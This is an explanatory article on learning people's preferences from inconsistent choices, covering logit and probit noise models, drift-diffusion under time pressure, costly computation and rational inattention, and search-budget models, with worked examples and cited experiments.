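# Bounded rationality in learning preferences from human choices: time pressure, limited computation and similar options

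## What does it mean to learn preferences from inconsistent choices?

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from what they choose. Economists use it to forecast demand, psychologists to study judgement, and AI developers to build software that acts on people's behalf. All of them face the problem that people often choose differently when given the same options twice. Suppose a person chooses between options A and B ten times and picks A seven times. What can a learner (any person or program that infers preferences from choices) conclude about that person's preferences?

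In textbook theory, a preference is a ranking in which a person places A above B, places B above A, or is indifferent. A utility function gives each option a number that respects the ranking, so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A. Revealed preference, an approach associated with the economist Paul Samuelson, infers preferences from choices. It treats a choice of A, when B was available, as evidence that u(A) is at least as great as u(B). If a person chooses between A and B ten times, a strict and stable preference should lead them to pick the same option every time. The theory allows them to pick A seven times only if they are indifferent.

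Ten choices are also weak evidence of a preference. Someone who tosses a fair coin each time will pick A seven or more times in ten about 17% of the time. Picking A 700 times in 1,000 would almost rule out coin-tossing, but it would leave a harder problem, because the person would clearly favour A and still choose B three times in ten. Economists use the term stochastic choice when the same person chooses differently among the same options on different occasions, in a way that only probabilities can describe.

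It also matters that the ten choices come from one person. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a 60% share for A in pooled data could mean that everyone picks A with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

### How often people reverse themselves

In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people simple gambles with larger and larger prizes. Acceptance rates rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, much like the curves psychologists obtain when they ask which of two sounds is louder. If people had fixed preferences, each person would have refused every gamble below some prize and accepted every gamble above it. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews this experiment and its successors. It reports that when people see the same pair of gambles twice, and the two gambles have roughly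 equal expected value, they typically change their choice about a quarter of the time. In the most extensive study it describes, John Hey had 53 people make the same hundred choices in five sessions. Individual rates of inconsistency ranged from 1% to 21%. Between the first two sessions people changed 11% of their choices on average, and only one participant made identical choices in the last three.

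When people reverse their choices on repeated questions, the variation seems to come from within them rather than from the order of the questions. Experimenters usually shuffle their questions between repeats, which could cause reversals because a gamble might look better after a poor one. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested this by showing 155 people 47 pairs of gambles four times each, sometimes in the same order and sometimes in a different one. Any two answers a person gave to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time, and matching the order made no difference.

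Many people change their answer to a question even when they know it is being repeated, so forgetting does not explain the inconsistency either. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) found that 90% of subjects varied their answers when other questions separated the repeats. When the same question came three times in a row, and subjects knew this in advance, 71% still did. Nearly all the variation was on questions where neither gamble was clearly better. Most of this evidence concerns small gambles, but Agranov and Ortoleva also ran short versions with ten times the stakes, with payments at different dates, and with money split between people. In each version, a third to a half of subjects varied their answers.

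Some of these reversals may not be errors, because a person who is indifferent between two options can switch between them without making a mistake. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), 308 people chose from fifteen menus of lotteries five times each. When the analysis allowed for ties, about a quarter of them made all 75 decisions consistently with a single stable ranking, and about half of that quarter revealed at least one tie. The other three quarters made choices that did not fit such a ranking even with ties allowed.

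### Utility plus noise

The standard repair keeps the utilities and adds a random term to each. In a random utility model the person picks A over B when

u(A) + n(A) > u(B) + n(B),

where the utilities stay fixed and the noises n(A) and n(B) are fresh random draws on every occasion. Rearranged, the condition reads n(B) − n(A) < u(A) − u(B). The person picks A unless the noise happens to favour B by more than A's lead. Write d for that lead, u(A) − u(B). The probability of choosing A then depends only on d and on how the difference between the two noises varies, and each assumption about the noise gives its own rule.

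Suppose the noises are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2 σ. The result is the probit rule:

P(A over B) = Φ( d / (√2 σ) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. With no lead, the rule gives a probability of one half, and with a lead much larger than σ, it gives nearly one. Setting the probability to 0.7 gives a lead of about 0.74σ, so under this model the person in the example values A more than B by about three quarters of the typical size of the noise.

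The logit rule starts from a lopsided noise distribution, the type I extreme value distribution, in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). Its attraction, as Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, notes, is that the difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve, which has a simple formula. The steps are short. Hold A's noise at some value x. The person picks A if B's noise falls below x + d, and that has probability exp(−exp(−β(x + d))). Now average over all values of x. The substitution t = exp(−βx) turns the average into the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−βd))) for t from zero to infinity, which gives

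P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)) = exp(βu(A)) / (exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))).

The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its utility. The multiplier β is called the precision. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the better option. Machine-learning researchers call this rule softmax or Boltzmann choice, or the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. One can also derive the rule without noise in the utilities, by assuming that the person trades off utility against the computation needed to choose. If a person chooses the better of two options 70% of the time, then βd = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, where d is the difference in utility.

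Neither formula specifies what the noise is. Rieskamp and colleagues distinguish theories in which the utilities themselves fluctuate, and the person always chooses the option with the highest utility at the time, from theories in which the utilities stay fixed and the act of choosing is unreliable. The logit rule is compatible with both, but the difference matters to anyone who acts on the estimate. If the person chose B on three of ten days, supplying A every day is right if those choices were slips, but wrong on three days if the person really wanted B. Agranov and Ortoleva add the possibility that people vary their answers on purpose.

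### From a list of choices to an estimate

Learners seldom get ten repeats of one question. More often they get a list of different comparisons, each made once, and look for utilities that fit the whole list. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, work through a small case in which an AI assistant has to learn how much butter a cook likes in risotto. All other ingredients stay fixed, and the amount of butter runs from 1 to 9. The assistant has no access to the cook's taste, only to eight comparisons. The cook prefers

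- 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, 6.5 to 5.5 and 3.5 to 8.5;
- 1 to 9, 7 to 1.5, 4.5 to 7.5 and 3.5 to 4.

The assistant begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all the taste curves it considers possible. (Benavoli and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a standard way to put probabilities on whole curves.) It then needs the likelihood of each curve, which is the probability of the recorded choices if that curve were the true one. For a cook who never errs, each comparison contributes a factor of 1 if the curve ranks the two amounts as the cook did, and 0 if it does not. The likelihood is the product of the eight factors, so it is 1 for a curve that agrees with every comparison and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which here removes every curve that disagrees with any of the cook's choices and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

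Eight comparisons already rule out many curves, including every curve with a single peak. The cook prefers 6.5 to 3.5 and 3.5 to 4, so the curve must fall between 3.5 and 4 and rise again before 6.5.

More comparisons rule out more candidate curves, but they never leave just one. After thirty, the assistant's average curve still differs in shape from the cook's true one, although both produce the same preferences. This is because the likelihood depends only on whether one utility exceeds another. Cubing all the utilities, or stretching the top of the scale a hundredfold, would leave every comparison unchanged. Consistent choices therefore determine only the order of the utilities, and any gaps between them in the assistant's estimate come from the prior. That is harmless if the assistant only has to pick the best of several known recipes, but the sizes of the gaps matter if it must weigh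 a safe recipe against one that may turn out superb or inedible.

Now suppose the cook, asked again, prefers 4 to 3.5. Every curve contradicts one of the two answers, every likelihood is zero, and the method breaks down. The probit rule rescues it. Each factor of 1 or 0 gives way to a probability, so that the first comparison contributes Φ((u(6.5) − u(3.5)) / (√2 σ)), and the likelihood is the product of all such terms. The two contradictory answers contribute Φ(x) and 1 − Φ(x), whose product is greatest when x is zero, and so they pull the estimates for 3.5 and 4 towards each other. (The risotto paper prints this formula without the √2. The same three researchers restore it in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The slip leaves the order of the utilities alone but shrinks every estimated gap by a factor of 1.4 for a given σ.)

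An unreliable cook can teach the assistant more than a reliable one. If the cook picks one amount of butter over another 70% of the time, and a third amount over a fourth 99% of the time, the gap in utility must be larger for the second pair, and the learner can use the error model to calculate how much larger. The second gap is about 4.4 times the first under the probit rule and about 5.4 times under the logit rule. Both calculations use the same choice frequencies, but they make different assumptions about how utilities lead to actual, sometimes mistaken, choices.

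Developers use the same kind of inference to train current language models. As Benavoli and colleagues describe, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model on those choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The person usually has to pick one, even when neither seems better.

### Three limits on choice

So far the noise is only a mathematical convenience. The usual explanation for it is bounded rationality. Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Two years earlier, his *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* had criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts, holds stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in complex situations, and chess shows why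 they could not. Eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking only for clearly won positions, Simon reduced the lines to examine in two test positions to fewer than a hundred. Simon's *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines the idea as rational choice that allows for the decision-maker's limits of "both knowledge and computational capacity". A boundedly rational person still pursues their own aims as well as their limited time, knowledge and computing ability allow.

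Benavoli and colleagues name three limits that can make choices look random. The first is time. A traveller who has to grab one of two sandwiches before the train leaves may take either. The second is computation. Si gives the example of choosing between health-insurance plans that differ in monthly cost, provider network and covered services, where one plan may be much better but hard to recognise as better. The third is limited discernibility, the inability to tell close options apart. Someone who must name a favourite between two risottos that differ by half a spoonful of butter will sometimes name the wrong one.

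Random utility models are usually used to represent all three, which is a substantial assumption because Simon's own examples involve rules of thumb, and these need not be random. In one example, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and must answer each offer before the next arrives. The seller may accept $16,000 and miss a later offer of $25,000, and would do the same every time. A learner that treats all error as noise around the true utilities cannot describe this seller well.

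Even when noise is the right description of inconsistent choices, repeating the same question cannot separate the strength of a preference from the amount of error. Suppose the logit rule is exactly right for the person who picks A seven times in ten, and utility is measured in pounds. The choices give the learner only the product βd = 0.85, where β is the person's precision and d is how much more A is worth to them than B. A could be worth £8.50 more if the person chose in a rush with a precision of 0.1, or 8.5 pence more if they chose with great care at a precision of 10. If the learner could replace B with A for a £2 fee, it should pay in the first case and refuse in the second, because its task is to serve the preference and not the error, but the ten choices are the same in both cases.

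## How does time pressure make choices look random?

People usually choose less consistently when they are in a hurry. The logit rule represents this as lower precision but doesn't explain why having less time lowers it. The drift-diffusion model offers an explanation. Psychologists developed it for perceptual tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, and have since applied it to choices between foods and between gambles. It assumes that people gather noisy evidence about which option is better and stop when they have enough, because they cannot simply look up how much they value each one.

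### From noisy evidence to the logit rule

A traveller who prefers cheese to ham has to pick one of two sandwiches before the train leaves. The balance of evidence starts at zero, and positive values favour cheese. It drifts upwards at a steady rate v because the traveller prefers cheese, while random noise pushes it up or down from moment to moment. The traveller takes the cheese sandwich if the evidence reaches an upper boundary, +a, and the ham sandwich if it reaches a lower boundary, −a. The size of the boundary, a, is the amount of evidence the traveller requires before choosing.

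To find the chance of each choice, imagine that the evidence moves in small equal jumps, up with probability p and down with probability q. Every path that ends at the upper boundary contains the same surplus of up-jumps over down-jumps, say n, however long it wanders first. Turn such a path upside down and it ends at the lower boundary instead, with a probability smaller by a factor of (p/q)ⁿ. Since every path to the cheese sandwich has a mirror image that leads to the ham, the odds of cheese against ham are (p/q)ⁿ to 1. As the jumps shrink towards continuous movement, with the noise scaled to a variance of one per unit of time, these odds become exp(2av) to 1. So

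P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)).

The mean decision time follows from this. Evidence grows by v per unit of time on average, so the average evidence at the moment of choice is v times the mean decision time. But the evidence at that moment is always either +a or −a, and with the probabilities above its average is a·tanh(av), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Therefore

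mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av).

*Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives both results for noise of any size.

The formula for accuracy is the logit rule. If the drift is proportional to the difference in utility, so that v = kd, then the precision β equals 2ak. Here k is the speed at which the person extracts evidence from a given difference in utility, and a is the amount of evidence they demand. For a drift of 0.5, three boundaries give these results:

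| Boundary a | Better option chosen | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Doubling the boundary from 1 to 2 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points but more than triples the decision time, a relationship psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A traveller who hears the whistle can lower the boundary, which makes their choices noisier even though the drift, and so the preference, is the same in every row. A learner that estimates the traveller's precision from leisurely choices at a boundary of 2, then applies it to hurried choices at a boundary of 0.5, will underestimate the traveller's preference for cheese, putting it at a quarter of its true strength.

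### Deadlines and lapses

A deadline can also cut thinking short before the evidence reaches any boundary. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) considers a person who must stop at a fixed time s and then picks whichever option is ahead. With unit noise, the evidence at time s is normally distributed with mean v·s and variance s, so the better option is ahead with probability Φ(v√s). This is the probit rule, and accuracy rises with the time allowed. If the deadlines equal the three mean times in the table, the person picks the better option 60%, 68% and 81% of the time. A boundary gives higher accuracy for the same average time because the person can stop early when the evidence is clear and think longer when it is not.

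In both cases the person uses whatever evidence they have. Someone who has not even finished reading the options may just pick one at random, which psychologists call a lapse. Suppose a person guesses on a fraction g of occasions, whatever the options, and otherwise follows the drift-diffusion model. They choose the better option with probability

g/2 + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−2av)),

which cannot exceed 1 − g/2 however large the drift.

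When a person only slightly prefers one option, lapses and a low boundary can produce the same error rate. If the drift is 0.5, a person with a boundary of 2 who guesses 68% of the time and a person with a boundary of 0.5 who never guesses both choose the better option 62% of the time. If the drift is 5, the guesser chooses it only 66% of the time, while the other person chooses it 99% of the time. A learner that fits a plain logit rule to the guesser's choices can account for errors on easy questions only by lowering its estimate of the precision or of the gap.

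The cap is this strict only if guesses are equally common for every pair of options. If people guess only when they run out of time, they guess less often on easy choices, because the evidence reaches the boundary sooner. With a boundary of 2, raising the drift from 0.5 to 5 cuts the mean decision time from 3.05 to 0.4.

### Why slow choices can be worse

In many experiments without a deadline, people's slower decisions are less accurate, unlike in the cases so far, where more time meant better choices. Fudenberg and colleagues explain this by asking when a person should stop thinking, if each moment of thought carries a constant penalty but improves the chance of choosing well.

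The best boundary depends on what the person knows at the start. Suppose the traveller knows how much better one sandwich is than the other, but not which one is better. If the evidence is still near zero after a long time, the traveller can only attribute this to chance, and is in the same position as at the beginning. The best boundary is then constant, and quick and slow choices are equally accurate. Usually, though, a person does not know the size of the difference either. Evidence that is still near zero after a long time then suggests that the options are about equally good, so there is little to gain from thinking further, and the best boundary falls towards zero over time.

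Fudenberg and colleagues closely approximate this falling boundary. With the settings from one of their simulations, the approximation is 10/(1 + t), where t is the time spent so far. In their version each option has its own noisy signal, which doubles the variance of the difference, so the odds of a correct choice are exp(d × boundary) to 1, where d is the utility difference. When d is 0.5, choices made at time 1 are right 92% of the time, compared with 73% at time 4 and 62% at time 9.

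Time pressure lowers this boundary further. In the approximation, the boundary is inversely proportional to the cost of time, so doubling the cost halves the precision at every moment. A fixed end date also makes the boundary fall, even for someone who knows the size of the difference, because evidence that arrives after the deadline is useless. These predictions depend on the assumed costs. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that any boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs over time, so showing that a person's boundary could be optimal is not very informative by itself.

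It follows that people make worse choices when they are given less time, but that when they can take as long as they like, their slowest choices tend to be their worst. Hard choices take longer, which is why *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses decision times as evidence about preferences.

Both effects appear in chess, where players divide a fixed amount of time among their moves and a computer can rate each one. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves by professionals in tournament games. The players chose the move the computer rated best 56.5% of the time, and this rate was about two percentage points lower for each extra minute spent on a move. But among moves that took equally long in positions of similar difficulty, the rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher for every extra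 ten minutes the player had left.

A computer's measure of difficulty may miss what a human finds hard. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied endgames with six pieces or fewer, for which computers have worked out perfect play. Some of these positions recur thousands of times in online games, so they could compare players facing the same position. Even then, players who thought for longer blundered more. Presumably a position that one player recognises at once can puzzle another, so difficulty depends on the player as well as the board.

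In the three-minute games that Anderson and colleagues examined, the blunder rate rose steeply as the clock approached zero but was nearly flat once a player had more than about ten seconds left. The position mattered more than the clock. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than similarly rated players who had over a minute but faced harder positions, where the share of legal moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher.

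Players in time trouble may also face different positions from players with time to spare, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the clock. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a neural network on 1.8 billion positions from online games to predict human moves from the board, the clocks and the pace of recent play. They then tested it on positions where the player had less than 5% of their time left. Human players blundered in 11.6% of these positions and the network in 11.4%. When the network was given the same positions with the clock readings of an unhurried game, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The experiment tested a model of human play rather than people, but it suggests that the clock causes a good part of the extra errors.

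They also trained a network that had no access to the clock. As players ran out of time, their average loss per move rose from 60 to 136 hundredths of a pawn. The network without the clock could learn only a compromise between hurried and unhurried play, so its moves were too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they had little. A preference learner that assumes the same average precision for every choice would make a similar mistake, exaggerating the differences in utility behind leisurely choices and understating those behind rushed ones.

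### When pressure changes which option people favour

A lower boundary moves choice probabilities towards one half but never past it. Someone who usually chooses cheese over ham when unhurried should therefore still choose cheese more often when rushed. Real choices do not always follow this pattern. *Stochastic representation decision theory* describes experiments in which the share of people choosing the less risky gamble rose from below half to above half as the time limit got shorter.

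A biased starting point can produce such a reversal. Suppose the traveller buys ham out of habit, so the evidence starts at −0.3 instead of zero, but the drift is still 0.5 towards cheese. With a boundary of 2, the traveller takes cheese 83% of the time. With a boundary of 0.5, the evidence starts more than halfway to the ham boundary, and the traveller takes cheese 29% of the time. A learner that saw only the rushed choices would infer that the traveller prefers ham.

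A head start doesn't always make a person's choices worse overall. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) shows that if the starting point correctly reflects what an ideal observer has already learned, average accuracy depends only on the boundary and the noise. The traveller's habit leads to mistakes because it carries no information about which sandwich is better.

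Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, add a bias of this sort to the logit rule and work out which patterns of choice under deadlines are consistent with it. The logarithm of the odds of A over B becomes β(t)d plus a constant, where t is the time allowed. The precision β(t) depends on the deadline, but the utilities and the constant do not. If precision rises with time, a learner that sees choices under several deadlines can therefore consider which option the person becomes more likely to choose when given more time, not just which option they choose more often.

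Noise can also be mistaken for a change in taste, as research on risk shows. According to *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, most studies find that time pressure makes people more willing to take risks when they stand to gain. The two experiments in *Tempus Fugit* found no such effect for gains, and found that people became more cautious about losses. In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) gave 43 current and former students the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, with 30 seconds for each choice in one block and 2 seconds in the other. The share of risky choices rose from 36% to 40% under pressure. People might have become more willing to take risks, but extra noise would also move the share towards 50%. Under the logit rule, a 30% cut in precision would produce the same rise.

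When the riskier gamble is clearly more attractive, boldness should make people choose it more often, and noise should make them choose it less often. Olschewski and Rieskamp ran a second experiment with 60 students and personal time limits that averaged about four seconds. Under pressure, the students chose very unattractive risky gambles more often and very attractive ones less often, as expected if time pressure adds noise. The researchers also fitted models with separate parameters for risk preference and noise. In both experiments, noise increased and risk preference did not change systematically, whether the models used a probit rule, a logit rule or a constant error rate.

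The second experiment included some pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the inferior gamble was the riskier one, students chose it 3.3% of the time without time pressure and 9.7% with it. When it was the safer one, they chose it 16.8% of the time without pressure and 22.5% with it. Guessing on an extra 14% of questions would raise the first rate from 3.3% to 9.7% and the second from 16.8% to 21%. Cutting the precision by a third would raise the first rate by the same amount, but would raise the second to 26%. The observed 22.5% is closer to the 21% expected from guessing, although averages over 60 people are a crude test.

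Missed deadlines can distort comparisons like these. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* separates people who answer in time from those who do not, and finds that ignoring this selection would greatly change the assessment of performance under pressure.

Some of Olschewski and Rieskamp's participants also seem to have changed their method under time pressure. The researchers estimated how many used a simple rule, such as comparing only the worst outcomes of the two gambles unless those were close. The estimate rose under pressure from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second, where the statistical evidence for a change was weaker. Choices became noisier even after allowing for such rules.

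A simple rule produces errors that are biased in a particular direction. Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022), in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, could detect this bias because they designed the task and knew which information mattered. Sixteen people sorted panels of symbols into two classes, with 1, 3 or 5 seconds per panel. One arrangement of symbols, which I will call the signal for class 1, appeared in 56% of class 1 panels and 12% of class 2 panels.

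Another appeared in every class 2 panel but only 62% of class 1 panels, so a panel without it had to be class 1. A third was equally common in both classes, so it gave no help. The best achievable score was about 80%. People scored 64% with five seconds, 62% with three and 52% with one.

With five seconds, people used both informative arrangements. With one second, they relied almost entirely on the signal for class 1. Anyone who looks only for that signal will assign a panel to class 2 whenever it is missing, even if the other informative arrangement is also missing and the panel must belong to class 1. Repeating the question would not average out this error. When Lindig-León and colleagues fitted a model with a single precision, the precision fell from 1.88 at five seconds to 0.78 at one second, but lowering it weakened the influence of both informative arrangements together. They could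 reproduce the shift to a single arrangement only with a model that separately limited the information people took in from each arrangement.

Time pressure can make choices less varied. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people played a game with four options whose rewards they had to learn by trying them. Each round had 20 choices, with either unlimited time or 400 milliseconds for each choice. Under time pressure, people's choices became more concentrated because they repeated the previous one more often, and they were less sensitive to how much reward it had given. Lower precision alone would have spread their choices more evenly over the four options.

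Wu and colleagues fitted a logit rule in which an option's score depended on its expected reward, the uncertainty about that reward, and whether the person had just chosen it. Under time pressure, the weight on expected reward fell from 9.2 to 7.3 and the bonus for uncertain options fell from 0.26 to 0.16, while the bonus for repeating a choice rose from 1.6 to 1.9. They also analysed decision times with a relative of the drift-diffusion model in which evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. Under pressure, people needed less evidence to choose, as expected, but they also accumulated it faster.

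Wu and colleagues regard this as a sensible adaptation, because weighing uncertain options takes time. But someone who keeps pressing the same key to respond in time makes very consistent choices, and a learner whose error model contains only value and noise would wrongly infer a strong preference from that consistency.

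## How does limited computation make choices look random?

Even without time pressure, a person may miss the better of two options because finding it takes too much work. Few people choosing health insurance, for example, list every likely illness and calculate what each plan would pay. Researchers model this limit in two ways. Some assume that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit, and rely on habit when more thought doesn't seem worthwhile. Others assume that people follow a sound method, such as looking ahead move by move, but stop before they finish. These models predict errors on different questions.

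### When thinking is costly

Suppose a driver can get to work by motorway or by the coast road, and out of habit takes the motorway four days in five. Today the coast road is better, with a utility of 1 against 0 for the motorway. The driver would always find this out if checking the traffic took no effort. But it does take effort, and how much depends on how far the driver's choice probabilities move from the habitual ones.

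The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p₀(x) is the habitual probability of option x, and p(x) is its probability after some thought, the divergence is

KL(p, p₀) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / p₀(x) ),

where the sum runs over all the options. It is zero if thinking changes nothing and positive otherwise. Settling on a rarely chosen option costs the most. For the driver, becoming certain to take the coast road means a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, while becoming certain to take the motorway means only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22.

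*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the logarithm from three assumptions. The computation needed to single out an option depends only on how probable the option was beforehand, less probable options need more computation, and the amounts needed for successive steps add up. Suppose a file is in one of eight equally likely drawers, and each question halves the number of drawers left. Finding the file takes three questions. The probabilities for the three steps multiply (½ × ½ × ½) while the amounts of computation add, and only a logarithm turns products into sums.

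The person chooses the probabilities p(x) that maximise expected utility minus the cost of thinking:

Σ p(x)u(x) − (1/β) KL(p, p₀).

The price of one unit of divergence is 1/β, so a large β means that thinking is cheap. To find the best probabilities, define

p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(βu(x)) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives u(x) = (1/β)[ln(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + ln Z]. Put this in place of u(x) in the quantity to maximise, and the habitual probabilities cancel, leaving

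(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(p, p\*).

The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the person does best by setting p equal to p\*, which makes the divergence zero. Under p\*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its habitual probability times exp(β × utility). If all options are equally habitual, p₀ cancels and this becomes the plain logit rule.

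With a precision of 1, the driver takes the coast road with probability 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8), or 40%. With a precision of 3, the probability is 83%. A driver with few resources therefore mostly takes the worse but familiar road. At a precision of 1, the 40% policy is still the driver's best option after subtracting a penalty for thinking. Always taking the coast road would bring a utility of 1 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net of −0.61. The 40% policy nets about 0.30, and following habit without any thought nets 0.20.

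The log odds are now βd plus a constant, the log of the habitual odds. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues proposed a rule of the same form for choices under deadlines. A learner that omits the constant would infer from the 40% that the driver prefers the motorway.

### Where habits come from

The habitual probabilities have so far been assumptions, but Matějka and McKay derive them in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. In their model, a person starts with beliefs about what each option might be worth and can investigate in any way before choosing, for example by asking friends, checking a timetable or ignoring one option altogether. Investigating lowers the person's utility in proportion to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals ln M when there are M equally likely possibilities. The expected fall corresponds to the number of yes-or-no questions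 the person expects to ask. Economists call this approach rational inattention because it can be sensible to leave some facts unexamined.

The best strategy again makes each option's probability proportional to p₀(x) exp(βu(x)), where 1/β is the utility given up per unit of information. But p₀(x) is now the probability that the person picks x, averaged over the situations they think they might face, so it depends on their strategy. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, these averages are equal and the rule reduces to plain logit. Unlike the random utility derivation, this one doesn't assume a particular shape for the noise.

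Deriving the habit can change the prediction a lot. Suppose the coast road is better one day in five and the motorway is better on the other four, and the better road is worth 1 and the worse one 0. A driver with a precision of 1 should never check the traffic and just take the motorway every day. Checking is worthwhile only above a precision of ln 4, or about 1.39. The table shows how often the driver takes the coast road on days when it is better.

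| Precision | No habit (plain logit) | Fixed habit of 20% | Habit derived from rational inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% | 80% |

At a precision of 1, the rationally inattentive driver is perfectly consistent. A learner looking for errors in the form of reversals would find none, even though the driver takes the worse road one day in five.

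### Falling back on habit

Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the habit formula with puzzles in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles arranged in a ring. The subject had to set the colours of three circles in the centre so that every patch had at least one match in colour and position, and only one of the eight possible settings worked. Thirty people practised on four puzzles, with ten seconds for each attempt. They then made 285 attempts that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing how long they would have. Some puzzles came up more often than others, so people could learn which answers were more likely to be right.

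In the fitted model, precision depended only on the time allowed, and utilities depended only on the puzzle. The model defined each person's habit as how often they gave each answer overall. The average divergence between the actual and fitted choice probabilities was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a logit rule without a habit. When people had less time, their answers shifted towards the ones they usually gave rather than spreading evenly over the eight settings. Each doubling of time raised precision by about the same amount. Ortega and Stocker measured the fit on the same choices they had used to estimate the models, so some of the habit model's advantage may come from its extra flexibility.

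The experiment also included a fifth puzzle that people had not practised, a colour-reversed version of the most common one. People presumably wanted to solve it as much as the others, but the utilities fitted to their answers were comparatively flat because they had not learned the solution. The fitted utilities therefore reflected people's knowledge as well as their aims. A learner that treated these utilities as preferences alone would conclude that people hardly cared about solving this puzzle.

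Habits may also be less fixed than the formula assumes. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had 600 milliseconds to respond after repeating a sequence of actions many times. Models that varied the habit with the number of repetitions fitted better than models that kept it constant. At least half the participants also seemed to adjust the habit's influence depending on whether it helped or hindered their current goal.

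### Stopping a search early

Calculating the ideal amount of thinking is harder than just looking for the best option. Ortega and Braun therefore suggest that people don't calculate this but search at random until their resources run out, and that only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and the resources used.

Suppose the driver recalls roads one at a time, with the habitual probabilities, and takes the best one recalled. The coast road comes up at least once in m draws with probability 1 − 0.8ᵐ, which is 20% for one draw, 36% for two and 83% for eight. Eight draws thus match a precision of 3. Ortega and Braun prove that random search and the habit formula give nearly the same probabilities when the number of draws and the precision are both large, but this is a weak result because both then choose the best option almost every time. With few draws the two can differ widely.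 If the coast road had a utility of 10 instead of 1, a driver following the formula at a precision of 3 would almost certainly choose it, but a driver with eight draws would still miss it 17% of the time, because a road's utility doesn't affect whether it comes to mind.

The same is true of more systematic methods. A chess player may consider each possible move, then the opponent's replies, then the next moves, and stop after a certain number of steps, called the search depth. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the effect of this limit with a maze that contains a blue star and an orange one. When both stars are easy to find, the agent heads for the orange one. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is the same length, but the star is harder to find, and the agent heads for the blue one. The utilities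 are the same in both mazes, so the logit rule gives the same choice probabilities for both and cannot explain the switch.

Jacob and colleagues propose a model that infers what agents want and how much they compute at the same time. On each move, the agent draws a budget b, such as a number of steps to look ahead, from its own distribution of budgets. It searches until it has used up the budget and then acts on what it has found. The budget is latent, meaning that the observer never sees it, so the probability of an action is an average over all possible budgets:

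P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action given the utilities and budget b).

The learner looks for the utilities and budget distributions that make the recorded actions most probable. Evaluating every budget takes no longer than evaluating the largest, because a search that goes 20 steps deep passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way. The same is true of any procedure that can stop at any point and return its best answer so far (an anytime algorithm).

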